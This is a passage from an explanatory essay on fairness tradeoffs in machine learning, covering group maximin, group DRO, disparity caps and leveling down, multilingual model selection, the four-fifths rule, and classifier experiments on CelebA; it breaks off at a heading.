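Under minimax training, groups that compete for a model's limited capacity tend to end up with equal scores, even when a small gain for one requires a large loss for another. Suppose a developer starting from model A can gain one point in Amharic by giving up three in English, while Hindi is unaffected. Amharic remains the worst-served language until it and English both reach 67.5, so minimax training keeps making the trade until then. If each Amharic point required giving up a hundred English points, the two scores would still meet, but at about 60.3.

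Diana and colleagues explain why this is common. Once no group can improve without another getting worse, a developer who can shift errors gradually will keep lowering the worst group's error until a second group's error is equally high. The remaining groups can still have lower errors. They also trained a model to predict violent crime in American communities, grouped by their largest racial group. Three groups finished with nearly equal squared errors of just under 0.02. The error for mostly white communities rose from 0.005 to slightly below that level.

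Equality is thus a by-product, and it does not always occur. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that minimax training should ideally end with the same loss for every group if their labels are equally noisy. If one group's labels contain many more mistakes, its loss may stay higher however much weight training gives it.

The standard version for large neural networks is group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2019) tested it on images and text. "Robust" here means that the model should do well on any mixture of the groups it later encounters. The hardest mixture consists entirely of the group with the highest loss, so preparing for every mixture means minimizing the largest group loss.

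Group DRO can fail when a network is large enough to fit every training example, because every group's training loss is then close to zero and there is no worst group left to help. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs used to predict hair color, fully trained networks scored 41.1% on new images from their worst group, with or without group DRO. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early, before the network could fit every example, group DRO reached 88.3% for the worst group and 91.8% on average. Its average accuracy was about three points below the ordinary, fully trained network's 94.8%, but its worst-group accuracy was about 47 points higher.

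Minimax training also allows pure leveling down. As a better-off group's weight approaches zero, the training objective gives the developer less reason to protect that group's score. In *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020) prevent this by adding a condition they call "no unnecessary harm". They consider only classifiers that no other available classifier dominates, and choose the one with the lowest worst-group error. Of the four invented models, this condition eliminates B and D before the comparison. C then wins, and if C were unavailable, A would win outright instead of tying with B.

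Their algorithm also raises the weights of groups that are doing badly, but every group keeps some positive weight. This rules out dominated models, because a model that dominated the chosen one would have a lower weighted sum of errors, and training would have selected it instead.

Whether harm is unnecessary still depends on which other models the developer could have had. C passes only if no available model dominates it, as one with scores of 90, 80 and 64 would. The condition also doesn't limit how much harm is acceptable when somebody gains from it. Martinez and colleagues predicted deaths in intensive care from clinical notes, with eight groups defined by age, ethnicity and whether the patient survived. Their method raised accuracy for the worst group from 19.0% to 72.6%, while accuracy over all patients fell from 89.5% to 76.2%.

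Diana and colleagues suggest a tie-break that gives more control over losses to other groups, which is to limit the largest group error and then minimize the overall error. In terms of accuracy, this means setting a floor for every group and choosing the model with the highest mean among those that meet it. A floor of 60 would select model A, and a floor of 62 would select model C. Whoever sets the floor decides whether raising the worst group's accuracy by a few more points justifies the losses to other groups.

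### Choosing multilingual models by their minimum

The proposal to select multilingual language models this way goes back to Choudhury and Deshpande's *How Linguistically Fair Are Multilingual Pre-Trained Language Models?* (2021). They imagined a researcher who tests two models on 15 languages. One model is better in ten languages, the other is better in three, and they tie in two. They found that researchers in this position usually compared unweighted averages without explaining why. They argued that this practice conflicts with the purpose of multilingual models, which is largely to serve languages with little data, and recommended choosing the model whose lowest score across languages is highest.

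In *DEPART*, Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues (2026) credit them with making the case for maximin over averages, but object that a single summary number does not show why some languages do worse.

Choudhury and Deshpande reread the published results of XTREME, a set of multilingual tests. A model called XLM-R had the best average on all nine tasks they examined, but another called MMTE had the best minimum on three:

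| Task | XLM-R mean | XLM-R minimum | MMTE mean | MMTE minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeling parts of speech | 72.6 | 15.9 | 72.3 | 43.1 |
| Recognizing names | 65.4 | 1.3 | 58.3 | 3.9 |
| Answering questions (TyDiQA) | 65.1 | 31.9 | 58.1 | 49.9 |

The case for MMTE is strong for parts of speech, where giving up 0.3 points of average performance raises the score in the worst language by 27 points. For recognizing names, raising the minimum from 1.3 to 3.9 means giving up seven points of average performance, and a tool with either score is useless. Group maximin ranks MMTE higher in both cases and doesn't distinguish between them. Choudhury and Deshpande advise evaluators to examine languages with unusually high or low scores before applying any rule, and to consider excluding them if the test data are unreliable. That would help if the 1.3 came from bad data, but not if the model really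 was that poor.

Their main theoretical argument derives maximin from a few principles, using a theorem by Peter Hammond and Steven Strasnick. One principle is that a model is better than any model it dominates. Another, which they call the least difference principle, applies when two models differ in only two scores. It favors the model in which the lower score is higher and the higher score is lower, as long as the order of the two scores stays the same. The ranking must also stay the same if we relabel the languages or apply the same increasing function to all the scores. These principles imply that if the available models include mixtures of one another, any best choice must have the highest minimum score.

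The derivation is valid, but anyone who objects to model E should already object to the premises. Under the least difference principle, a change that raises Amharic from 60 to 60.1 and lowers English from 90 to 60.2 is an improvement. The condition about increasing functions has a similar effect. Such a function can stretch or shrink any difference between scores while preserving their order, so the ranking can't depend on the size of a loss. The theorem also doesn't show that every model with the highest minimum is a best choice. If A and B were the only models, both would have the highest minimum, but the dominance principle rules out B. Choudhury and Deshpande recommend leximin for such ties.

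In another of their arguments, an evaluator wants the highest weighted average but doesn't know how much each language will matter once people start using the model. A cautious evaluator might judge each model by the weighting that gives it the lowest average. That means putting all the weight on the model's lowest score, so this evaluator ranks models by W.

This is a good reason to look at the minimum, but the caution is excessive if the worst case is that every user speaks Amharic. Choudhury and Deshpande allow evaluators to restrict the weights to realistic ones, which makes a large difference here. Suppose each of the three languages must have a weight of at least m. The worst case then gives the lowest-scoring language all the remaining weight, and the models score as follows:

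- A: 60 + 50m
- B: 60 + 11m
- C: 64 + 28m

With m = 0, this is group maximin, and A ties with B, but A beats B for any m above zero. C beats A by 66.8 to 65 at m = 0.1, but A beats C by 70 to 69.6 at m = 0.2. An evaluator who was sure that English and Hindi would each get at least a fifth of the total weight would therefore choose A, even while assuming the worst about how the remaining weight is divided.

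### What "Rawlsian" means here

Binns (2017), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, had already asked whether fairness requires equalizing chances of a benefit or minimizing harm to the least advantaged. The second idea is usually associated with the philosopher John Rawls, whose difference principle requires economic inequalities to work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged members of society. Choudhury and Deshpande call their proposal Rawlsian.

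As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains, Rawls's difference principle applies to what he called the basic structure of society, which includes its constitution, property law, economic system and the family. Rawls singled these out because they shape people's prospects over a whole life. The principle also ranks below equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity. A language model's test accuracy is a much narrower matter, and the group with the lowest score need not be the least advantaged in Rawls's sense. Some English speakers, for example, are far worse off than some Amharic speakers.

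Choudhury and Deshpande depart further from Rawls by treating each language as an entity in its own right instead of as a group of people. They do so for the practical reason that benchmarks measure performance on linguistic tasks, not how useful a system is to its users. They note that a predictive keyboard might be more useful to speakers of some languages than a system that can judge whether one sentence follows from another. Treating languages this way weakens the appeal to Rawls, because his argument concerns the life prospects of people, and languages don't have life prospects.

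One reply is that an evaluator can use maximin without adopting Rawls's theory. In *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi treat the difference principle as maximin applied in one particular context, and use "maximin" for other applications. They note that Rawls illustrated his principle with the average expectations of social classes, whereas most theories of distributive justice concern individuals. Rawls is therefore a better precedent for group scores than most of his rivals. But an evaluator who adopts only maximin can't rely on Rawls's arguments about society and has to justify using it to select models.

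Those arguments don't transfer easily. Rawls imagined people choosing the principles of their society without knowing what position they would occupy in it, and argued that they should follow maximin, which means making the worst position as good as possible. But he wrote that maximin "is not, in general, a suitable guide for choices under uncertainty". In a version of his example, one option pays either nothing or 100, and the other pays either 0.01 or 1. Maximin selects the second option because its worst payoff is higher, which would normally be a foolish choice.

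Rawls thought maximin made sense when the guaranteed minimum was good enough that people would care little about getting more, and when the alternatives could lead to something intolerable. A third condition was having little or no basis for estimating probabilities, though he later gave this less importance. It also mattered to him that the choice was permanent. Model selection sometimes meets the first two conditions. If a medical assistant is safe to use at 64% accuracy and dangerous at 60%, there is a good case for choosing C over A. But on most tests, people care a great deal about the difference between 66% and 90%. Developers also often know roughly how many people use each language, and they can replace a model within months.

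The economist John Harsanyi objected that people who don't know which position they will occupy should assume that each is equally likely, and so choose the option with the highest average. Someone equally likely to speak English, Hindi or Amharic would then choose A, with an expected accuracy of 76.7, over C, with 73.3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends Rawls by arguing that nobody should gamble with basic liberties and life prospects. It compares the choice to buying insurance, which is sensible even for people who enjoy taking risks. This argument is strong when a low score does serious harm, but not when it only means a few more wrong answers on a quiz.

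Maximin can also leave every group worse off on average when developers apply it to one product at a time. Suppose a company has to choose between two models for each of two products. For a translation tool, the first model scores 50 in Amharic and 90 in Hindi, and the second scores 51 and 52. For a tutoring tool, the first model scores 90 in Amharic and 50 in Hindi, and the second scores 52 and 51. Maximin chooses the second model both times, so each language averages 51.5 across the two products. The rejected models would have given each language an average of 70.

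A defender can answer that real disadvantages rarely cancel out so neatly. *DEPART* supports this. Uppadhyay and colleagues tested seven models on 15 benchmarks covering 63 languages and found that mostly the same languages were hard for all the models. Average scores rose from 0.42 for languages with the fewest resources to 0.70 for those with the most. If the same languages lag everywhere, choosing product by product loses less than the example suggests, but a maximin leaderboard would then keep ranking models by the same few languages.

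### Giving the worst group more weight, but not all of it

Many people who are attracted to maximin may want only to give the worst-served group extra weight, as the priority view does. One family of prioritarian sums ranks models by

V_k = −(s_1^(−k) + s_2^(−k) + … + s_n^(−k)),

where a larger k gives more priority to low scores. A beats B for every positive k, as it does under any prioritarian sum, but the trade between A and C depends on k. To keep the numbers readable, we can divide every score by 60, which doesn't affect the ranking:

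| k | Model A | Model C | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1.718 | −1.738 | A |
| 4 | −1.514 | −1.477 | C |

At model A's scores, a small gain in Amharic counts about five times as much as an equal gain in English when k is 3, and about 7.6 times as much when k is 4. Someone who thinks a five-to-one weighting favors Amharic enough should keep model A.

As k increases, the ranking approaches leximin's, but it reproduces the more extreme verdicts only when k is very large. Model E, which scores 61 in every language, first overtakes A at k = 67, counting in whole numbers. At that value, a small gain in Amharic counts nearly a trillion times as much as an equal gain in English.

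The weights can also depend on rank. Buchak's *Relative Priority* defends the view that people's interests matter more when they are worse off than others, but that inequality is not bad in itself. One of its examples gives the worst-off person's level a weight of 5, the next person's 3 and the best-off person's 1. With these weights, model A scores 630 and model C 628. Raising the largest weight from 5 to 6 puts C ahead, 692 to 690. Model A beats B under either set of weights, because the English and Hindi scores always have positive weight.

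## How a limit on the gap treats losses to better-off groups

Group maximin at worst ignores an improvement in English, but under a disparity cap the same improvement can turn a pass into a fail.

### A ceiling on every group

Suppose that some group h can reach a score of at most m, given the data, money and time that the developer has. Now take any model that passes a cap of ε points. Its highest and lowest scores are at most ε apart, so no group can score more than ε above group h. For every group g,

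s_g ≤ s_h + ε ≤ m + ε.

The cap therefore sets a ceiling of m + ε for every group, including groups for which the developer could do much better.

Model C scores 80 in English, 76 in Hindi and 64 in Amharic. If 64 is the best the developer can do in Amharic, a ten-point cap limits the other two scores to 74, and C fails. But if the developer lowers the English score by six points and the Hindi score by two, the model passes with 74, 74 and 64. The cap therefore rewards pure leveling down. Under group maximin, the two versions tie at 64.

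The cap also blocks improvements. Suppose the developer has released the version with scores of 74, 74 and 64, and then finds a training method that raises the English score to 80 and changes nothing else. The new model would be worse for nobody, but it would fail the cap, so English speakers would have to wait for it until somebody found a way to raise the Amharic score.

If Amharic can still improve, the developer can instead bring C within the cap by raising Amharic from 64 to 70, with no loss in English or Hindi. Each point gained in Amharic raises the highest score the cap allows by a point, so every language that would otherwise be above that limit loses one point less. For C, each of the first two points gained in Amharic would spare both English and Hindi a point, and each of the next four would spare English a point. In a test of 42 languages, one more point in the worst language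 could spare a point in each of the other 41. A cap can therefore give a developer a strong reason to help the worst-served group. But the developer will compare the effort and expense of doing so with those of leveling down, and making a model worse is easy. Sending English questions to a smaller model would even save money.

### Differences, ratios and error rates

A ratio cap requires the lowest score, m, to be at least some fraction r of the highest, so the highest score can be at most m/r instead of m + ε. With r = 0.8 and m = 64, that limit is 80, compared with 74 under the ten-point cap, so C passes the four-fifths ratio but not the ten-point cap.

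The ratio is stricter than the ten-point cap when the worst-served group can't reach 40. If that group can reach only 20, the others may score up to 30 under the cap but only 25 under the ratio. If it can reach 40, both rules limit the others to 50, and above that the ratio is more lenient. No model can fail the ratio once every group scores at least 80, because 80 is four fifths of a perfect score.

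A limit on the ratio of error rates gives different results again. Suppose the highest error rate may be at most 1.25 times the lowest, where 1.25 is the reciprocal of four-fifths. The table compares model C with its leveled-down version, a version with half as many right answers in every language, and a version with half as many errors in every language.

| Version of C | English | Hindi | Amharic | Gap | Lowest ÷ highest accuracy | Highest ÷ lowest error |
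|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 | 76 | 64 | 16 | 0.80 | 1.80 |
| Leveled down | 74 | 74 | 64 | 10 | 0.86 | 1.38 |
| Half the right answers lost | 40 | 38 | 32 | 8 | 0.80 | 1.13 |
| Half the errors removed | 90 | 88 | 82 | 8 | 0.91 | 1.80 |

Only the version with scores of 40, 38 and 32 meets the cap on error ratios. The best version halves every error rate, which leaves the ratio unchanged, so it fails by as much as the original. Both the best and worst versions meet the ten-point cap.

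The ratio of accuracies does better here, since a developer can't improve it by losing the same share of right answers in every language. Pure leveling down can still improve it. Model A, with scores of 90, 80 and 60, fails the four-fifths ratio but would pass if English and Hindi both fell to 75.

Error ratios are still worth looking at, because a group with 98% accuracy gets twice as many wrong answers as a group with 99%, which matters a great deal if each wrong answer is a missed diagnosis. But capping the error ratio at 1.25 would hold the better-served group to 98.4% accuracy in this example.

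### The four-fifths rule

The four-fifths figure comes from the US federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which date from 1978, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests*. The rule compares the rates at which an employer selects applicants from different groups. If an employer hires 50% of the men who apply and 30% of the women, the women's rate is three fifths of the men's. The Guidelines generally treat a ratio below four fifths as evidence of adverse impact, but the employer can still defend the hiring process by showing that it is suited to the job.

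The rule's legal standing is now in doubt. The Guidelines interpret Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, under which an employer can be liable for a practice with a disparate impact. Such a practice excludes some groups more than others without a good reason, even if nobody meant to discriminate. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded in June that the Guidelines "embrace an unconstitutional reading" of Title VII, and the Department announced that the Guidelines had pressured employers into racial discrimination. That complaint is partly about incentives, since an employer can correct a ratio by changing whom it hires while keeping a bad test.

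CWC's *DOJ Opinion Letter Questions EEOC Disparate Impact Framework and Uniform Guidelines* explains that the opinion binds the executive branch but not the courts. Employers can therefore still lose disparate-impact cases, as Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) tells the firm's clients. Law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson argue that the opinion misdescribes how the standard of proof works, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines. The commission does not appear to have completed the withdrawal.

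The rule in employment law is a poor precedent for a cap on accuracy gaps. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for 80 jobs, and the employer hires 50 men and 30 women. Hiring 44 men and 36 women instead would satisfy the rule, and the six jobs men lost would go to women. But lowering a model's accuracy in English does not raise its accuracy in Amharic.

### Why accuracy and parity together push a group down

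Developers seldom intend to make a product worse for anyone, but Mittelstadt and colleagues explain how this can happen when developers look for the most accurate classifier that treats groups equally. A requirement of equal rates doesn't specify what the rates should be. If a hospital must give the same share of Black and white patients a positive result, it can give one to everybody, to nobody, or to any share in between. The developer then chooses the most accurate option, which means changing the least certain predictions, because those changes reduce accuracy the least.

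A classifier is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite a 2017 proof by Sam Corbett-Davies and others that the most accurate way for such a classifier to reach parity is a greedy strategy that raises the disadvantaged group's rate and lowers the advantaged group's.

Some invented numbers for their cancer-screening case show how this works. Take 1,000 Black patients and 1,000 white patients, with 100 future lung cancers in each group. The software estimates each patient's risk:

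| Estimated risk | Black patients | Their cancers | White patients | Their cancers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50 | 40 | 75 | 60 |
| 60% | 0 | 0 | 50 | 30 |
| 40% | 50 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 100 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 200 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| About 1% or lower | 600 | 0 | 875 | 10 |

The software labels a patient high risk when the estimate is above 50%, because that threshold minimizes mistakes. It then catches 40 of the cancers in Black patients and 90 of those in white patients.

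The developer now has to narrow this gap of 50 points and wants to add as few mistakes as possible. One option is to move the 50 Black patients with an estimate of 40% to high risk. This catches 20 more cancers but causes 30 more false alarms, so it adds ten mistakes and narrows the gap by 20 points. The other option is to move the 50 white patients with an estimate of 60% to low risk. This misses 30 more cancers but avoids 20 false alarms, so it also adds ten mistakes, but it narrows the gap by 30 points. A developer who cares only about accuracy and the gap will choose the second option first, because it adds a third of a mistake per point instead of half.

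The table gives the most accurate result under several limits on the gap, followed by two alternatives that avoid any loss to white patients.

| Rule | Black patients' cancers caught | White patients' cancers caught | Cancers missed | Correct results out of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 40 | 90 | 70 | 1,885 |
| 20-point cap | 40 | 60 | 100 | 1,875 |
| 10-point cap | 50 | 60 | 90 | 1,870 |
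| Equal rates | 60 | 60 | 80 | 1,865 |
| Raise Black patients' rate to 60 | 60 | 90 | 50 | 1,875 |
| Raise Black patients' rate to 90 | 90 | 90 | 20 | 1,735 |

The 20-point cap produces pure leveling down, because the software misses 30 more cancers among white patients and catches no more among Black patients. With the same number of correct results, the developer could have caught 20 more cancers among Black patients without changing the results for white patients, but the resulting 30-point gap would exceed the cap. Requiring fully equal rates helps Black patients, but only by moving the 50 Black patients with an estimate of 40% to high risk, and the software then misses 80 cancers in total instead of the original 70.

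Lowering a detection rate always adds less than one mistake per newly missed cancer, because each miss is one mistake and some false alarms disappear along with it. There is no such limit on the mistakes added by raising a rate. Among patients with a 10% risk, for example, the software has to call ten people high risk to catch one more cancer. That removes one miss but causes nine false alarms, a net increase of eight mistakes.

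How much each group's rate changes depends on how its patients' risks are distributed and on the relative sizes of the groups. Real risk estimates are spread more smoothly than these, so both groups usually contain some patients with risks close to 50%, and both groups' rates change. If there were only a tenth as many Black patients, with the same mix of risks, raising their rate by a point would add a tenth as many mistakes, and accuracy under equal rates would be highest at 80%.

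Accuracy also weights a false alarm the same as a missed cancer, which few doctors would accept. If the developer weighted a missed cancer ten times as heavily, the software would classify every patient with a risk above about 9% as high risk. It would then catch all 100 of the Black patients' cancers and 90 of the white patients', with many more false alarms, and would meet the ten-point cap without further changes. Much of the harm in this example therefore comes from combining a cap with a poor measure of what patients need.

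### Would a better method avoid the loss?

Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, prove a result for yes-or-no decisions that limits how far a better training method could narrow the gap without these losses. They consider every possible way of deciding from a given set of information about each person, and ask which ways are optimal, meaning that no alternative improves either fairness or the decision maker's outcome without worsening the other.

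The optimal rules set a separate cutoff for each group and apply it to each person's estimated probability. In the cancer example, the 20-point cap raises the white patients' cutoff above 60% and leaves the Black patients' cutoff unchanged. Earlier theorems covered only full parity, but the theorem behind this result covers every degree of partial fairness, including a cap. It also covers fairness measures that are based on the worst-off group or give it extra weight.

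The result doesn't depend on whether developers adjust the data before training, change the training itself, or alter the decisions afterwards. If they want the best combination of fairness and performance, they will tend to arrive at the same rules. Wilms and Heitz give an example in which a training method ends up with separate cutoffs for two groups even though it has no direct access to group membership. If the optimal rule under a cap lowers one group's rate, a better algorithm will lower it too.

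Some of the optimal rules favor people with a lower probability of success over people with a higher one. Earlier researchers had found that this can happen when a fairness rule requires positive decisions to turn out well equally often in each group. For example, if a lender's applicants in one group all have a 70% chance of repaying, while the other group has some applicants at 70% and some at 95%, the lender can lend to both groups at equal repayment rates only by turning away everyone at 95%. Wilms and Heitz found that such rules can also be optimal when a fairness measure accounts for how much each decision helps or harms the person.

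The theorem applies less well to language models, which do much more than make yes-or-no decisions and have no cutoff that a developer can move for English. It also assumes that the available information is fixed. A hospital that collected better records on Black patients could raise their rate without causing more false alarms, just as better Amharic data would raise m.

Wilms and Heitz connect their work to the question in discrimination law of whether a decision maker could have achieved the same goal with less inequality. According to the National Law Review, the Office of Legal Counsel thinks the person suing should have to identify a less unequal alternative that serves the employer's legitimate needs equally well. Knowing the best possible combinations of fairness and performance would help settle whether one exists.

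### Can a loss be worth accepting?

The case against the cap so far holds only if nobody gains when English speakers lose. Others can gain when the value of a good depends on how much of it other people have. Suppose an English speaker and an Amharic speaker both use a model to prepare applications for the same research grant. If the model gets worse in English only, the Amharic speaker receives the same help as before but has a better chance of winning. The group scores show pure leveling down, even though the change shifts chances of winning from one group to the other.

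To use this defense, a developer would need evidence that speakers of the two languages compete for something in fixed supply, that the quality of the model's answers affects who gets it, and that English speakers can't simply switch to another model. The competitive uses would also have to matter enough to outweigh the others, such as questions about the dose of a medicine, where a wrong answer to an English speaker benefits nobody.

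A loss to one person frees something for someone else only in some applications. Weerts and colleagues contrast software that picks job applicants for a limited number of interviews with software that approves loans for a lender with no fixed number to give out. Rejecting a job applicant opens an interview place for another, but rejecting a loan applicant doesn't make a loan available to anyone else.

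Mittelstadt and colleagues accept the defense for scarce goods. American colleges have historically spent far more on prestigious men's sports than on women's teams, and most could not afford to fund every team at that level, so equality may require cutting the men's budgets. But they argue that scarcity does little to justify leveling down in classifiers. Detecting one patient's cancer doesn't reduce another patient's chance of a correct result, and a classifier usually has no information about how much of any resource there is to share. They accept that decision makers could choose to lower performance for historically advantaged groups across a whole sector to remove an unfair advantage. That policy would be chosen for a reason, whereas a cap on a benchmark applies equally to grant applications and medical questions.

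A second defense concerns how people stand in relation to one another. In *What Should Egalitarians Believe?*, O'Neill (2008) argues that inequality is bad because it marks some people as inferior, gives some power over others, weakens self-respect, encourages servility and damages social relations. He rejects the idea that it is bad in itself, which he finds "merely arithmetic". He compares a class-ridden society, with half the people at 100 and half at 150, with a more equal one where everyone is at 99. He thinks the second is better in at least one way, because it has less servility and domination, and could even be better overall.

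This is a reply to Parfit's claim that leveling down improves nothing. O'Neill thinks that almost every real reduction in inequality benefits someone in some respect, for example by increasing their self-respect. He accepts the leveling-down objection only in unusual cases. In his example, a society with half its people at 150 and half at 100 becomes one where everyone is at 75 and the two groups take turns oppressing each other. The change makes people equally well off but worsens their relations, so he sees no egalitarian reason to welcome it.

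Some gaps between languages could do the kind of harm O'Neill describes. If a city answers residents' questions through a model that works well in English and badly in Amharic, Amharic speakers may reasonably conclude that the city takes them less seriously. How they would gain from worse English answers is less clear, since they would get as many wrong answers as before. Defending a cap on these grounds would require evidence that people notice the gap, that it affects their standing or self-respect, and that worse English answers would reduce that harm. Interviews with residents before and after a change could provide this evidence, but group scores can't. O'Neill also gives more weight to inequalities between people in close contact, and none to those between people who could never interact, so the case for a cap is stronger for a city's own service than for a benchmark of 42 languages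 from around the world.

Mittelstadt and colleagues reply that leveling down can make relations between groups worse. They draw on the legal scholar Deborah Brake and on American court cases. When a court order required Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed all of them, and in 1971 the Supreme Court upheld the closure. Black and white residents were then equal in having no public pools, but the city had shown that it would rather give up the pools than share them. In another case, a school district had excluded a student from an honor society over her pregnancy, marital status and living situation. After she won in court, the district left the society, so she still didn't get in and other students lost their places.

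These cases show that a smaller gap is poor evidence of better relations, and that the reasons for a loss affect what it means to people. They don't refute O'Neill, who could say that closing the pools did nothing to improve relations between Jackson's residents.

The third defense is about incentives. A company that can't sell its model in English until the model improves in Amharic has a financial reason to improve it. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe a version of this in which developers lower performance for an advantaged group to make a very unequal model harder to sell. They expect the tactic to work best where that group includes most of the customers or has the most political power. Their precedent is Benton County, Oregon, which tried to help same-sex couples gain the right to marry by suspending all marriage licenses until the courts had ruled on the state's marriage law.

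Whether the pressure works depends on prices. Suppose that each point of accuracy in English is worth $2 million to the developer of model C, and each point in Hindi $0.5 million. The developer has to bring the gap down from 16 points to ten. The cheapest way of doing so depends on what it costs to gain a point in Amharic:

| Cost of a point in Amharic | English | Hindi | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|
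| $1 million | 80 | 76 | 70 |
| $2.2 million | 76 | 76 | 66 |
| $3 million | 74 | 74 | 64 |

At $1 million a point, the cap works as its defenders hope. At $2.2 million, the developer pays for two points, each of which saves a point in both English and Hindi, and then cuts English by four. At $3 million, the developer only levels down. The cap therefore stops pushing the developer to improve the worst-served language when improving it costs the most. A rule the developer could not pass by making English worse, such as a minimum score for every language, would keep up that pressure.

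A test of the incentive defense would compare developers who face a cap with similar developers who don't, and follow their group scores over several releases. If the defense is right, Amharic scores should rise faster under the cap, and any losses in English should be temporary. The test would also have to count what users lost while a better model stayed off the market. Amharic speakers would be among those users if the model they had in the meantime scored below 64% in Amharic.

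Mittelstadt and colleagues grant that a deliberate loss can draw attention to a gap, but add that leveling down does not do so by itself. Benton County acted openly and meant the suspension to be temporary. In machine learning, they argue, most leveling down is unintentional and invisible. It happens because it is the easiest way to satisfy a formula, and few developers think it needs a justification. A developer who has cut C to 74, 74 and 64 can release it, and has no new reason to work on Amharic until the cost of improving Amharic performance falls.

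## What experiments on classifiers found

Researchers can look for unintended leveling down by training a classifier twice, once in the ordinary way and once with a method designed to make it fairer, and comparing each group's scores. Most studies don't report scores by group, but those that do have found gains for some groups with losses for others, leveling down, declines across groups, and some cases in which every group gained.

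### Losses for both men and women

*Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues, 2022) made this comparison on CelebA, the celebrity photographs on which Sagawa and colleagues had tested group DRO. The classifiers were neural networks that gave yes-or-no answers about 13 attributes, such as eyeglasses, bangs and smiling. The groups were men and women, as labeled by annotators. The paper compared each fairness method with its own ordinary baseline. For every model, it reported results from the point in training when the worse-served group's accuracy was highest, which should have favored that group.

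Studies of these methods often measure success by the gap between groups in recall, the share of people with an attribute whom the classifier correctly identifies. The table gives each group's change from the baseline, in percentage points, averaged over the 13 attributes.

| Method | Lower accuracy | Higher accuracy | Lower recall | Higher recall | Recall gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting the examples | −0.46 | −0.31 | +2.65 | −4.88 | 15.20 → 7.67 |
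| Predicting attribute and gender jointly | −0.13 | +0.03 | −2.03 | −2.16 | 15.20 → 15.08 |
| Separate output layers for men and women | −0.59 | −0.62 | +8.96 | +3.32 | 15.20 → 9.56 |
| Hiding gender from the classifier | −1.44 | −0.51 | −16.37 | −12.70 | 15.20 → 18.87 |
| Adding synthetic images | −0.29 | −0.43 | −0.09 | −3.52 | 12.54 → 9.11 |
| Penalty on the recall gap | −2.28 | −0.04 | −9.00 | −17.77 | 12.54 → 3.77 |
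| FairMixup, which trains on blended examples | −5.08 | −3.43 | −28.65 | −33.04 | 7.97 → 3.58 |

All seven methods lowered accuracy for the worse-served group, and six also lowered it for the better-served group. But six of the seven narrowed the recall gap, so a paper that reported only that gap and overall accuracy could have presented most of these results as a reasonable tradeoff between accuracy and fairness.

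The penalty and FairMixup ended with the smallest recall gaps, but they did so by making performance worse for both groups. FairMixup's recall fell by about 29 points for one group and 33 for the other. Adding synthetic images came very close to pure leveling down in recall, because one group lost 3.5 points and the other barely changed. Reweighting raised recall for one group and lowered it for the other.

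Zietlow and colleagues write that the better-served group usually lost more. This is true of recall under the methods that narrowed the gap most, but under five of the seven methods the group with lower accuracy lost more accuracy. With the penalty, the accuracy gap grew from 4.3 to 6.6 points while the recall gap shrank from 12.5 to 3.8, so whether the penalty would help a model meet a disparity cap depends on which measure is capped.

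Recall is also easy to raise, since a classifier that labels every case positive has perfect recall for both groups. For this reason, Zietlow and colleagues recommend judging models by the accuracy of the worst-served group.

### Why a constraint on training data did so little

Zietlow and colleagues explain these losses by splitting each group's error into three parts. Noise, N, is error that no model could avoid because people label the same case differently. Bias, B, is systematic error, such as a straight line makes when it has to follow a curve. (This is the statistical sense of the word and has nothing to do with prejudice.) Variance, V, is the extra error a model makes on new cases because it learned from one sample of data and not another. For groups 1 and 2, the gap in error is

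|N_1 + B_1 + V_1 − (N_2 + B_2 + V_2)|.

In a small model, noise and bias usually make up most of the error. Both appear in the training data, so a developer who equalizes errors on that data can expect much of the improvement to carry over to new cases.

A large image classifier can fit nearly every training photograph, so its bias is close to zero. Most image datasets also record only one label per photograph, which leaves no measured disagreement and therefore no noise. What remains is approximately

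|V_1 − V_2|,

and this gap appears only on new photographs. In the training data both groups already have almost no errors, so a constraint that requires equal error rates there has nothing left to change. Group DRO had run into the same obstacle when Sagawa and colleagues let their networks train to the end.

The methods still narrowed gaps on new photographs, which can happen without helping the worse-served group. Suppose a classifier makes errors on 6% of one group and 10% of the other. If a developer replaced half of its answers with coin flips, the error rates would rise to 28% and 30%, and the gap would fall from four percentage points to two. Zietlow and colleagues suggest that a penalty or unsuitable synthetic images may add similar noise to training. They did not test these explanations separately for each method.

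If variance causes the gap, the remedy is more training examples with more variety. Zietlow and colleagues made new training images by blending similar faces with an image generator. The worse-served group's accuracy rose from 90.14% to 90.35% and the better-served group's from 94.46% to 94.59%. These gains are small, but no method in the table above raised the worse-served group's accuracy. The recall gap widened from 12.5 to 15.1 points, so a cap on that gap would have penalized the developer for the improvement.

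Zietlow and colleagues did find a tradeoff when they used four groups defined by gender and the correct answer, such as men without eyeglasses. They made extra images for whichever group was doing worst. With 160,000 training photographs, this raised the worst-group score from 61.74% to 68.06% and lowered overall accuracy from 87.37% to 85.77%. A classifier that predicts an attribute more often gets more answers right for people who have it and fewer for people who don't, so raising one group's score can lower the other's. The same tradeoff need not arise between men and women as a whole.

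### Trades in tabular data

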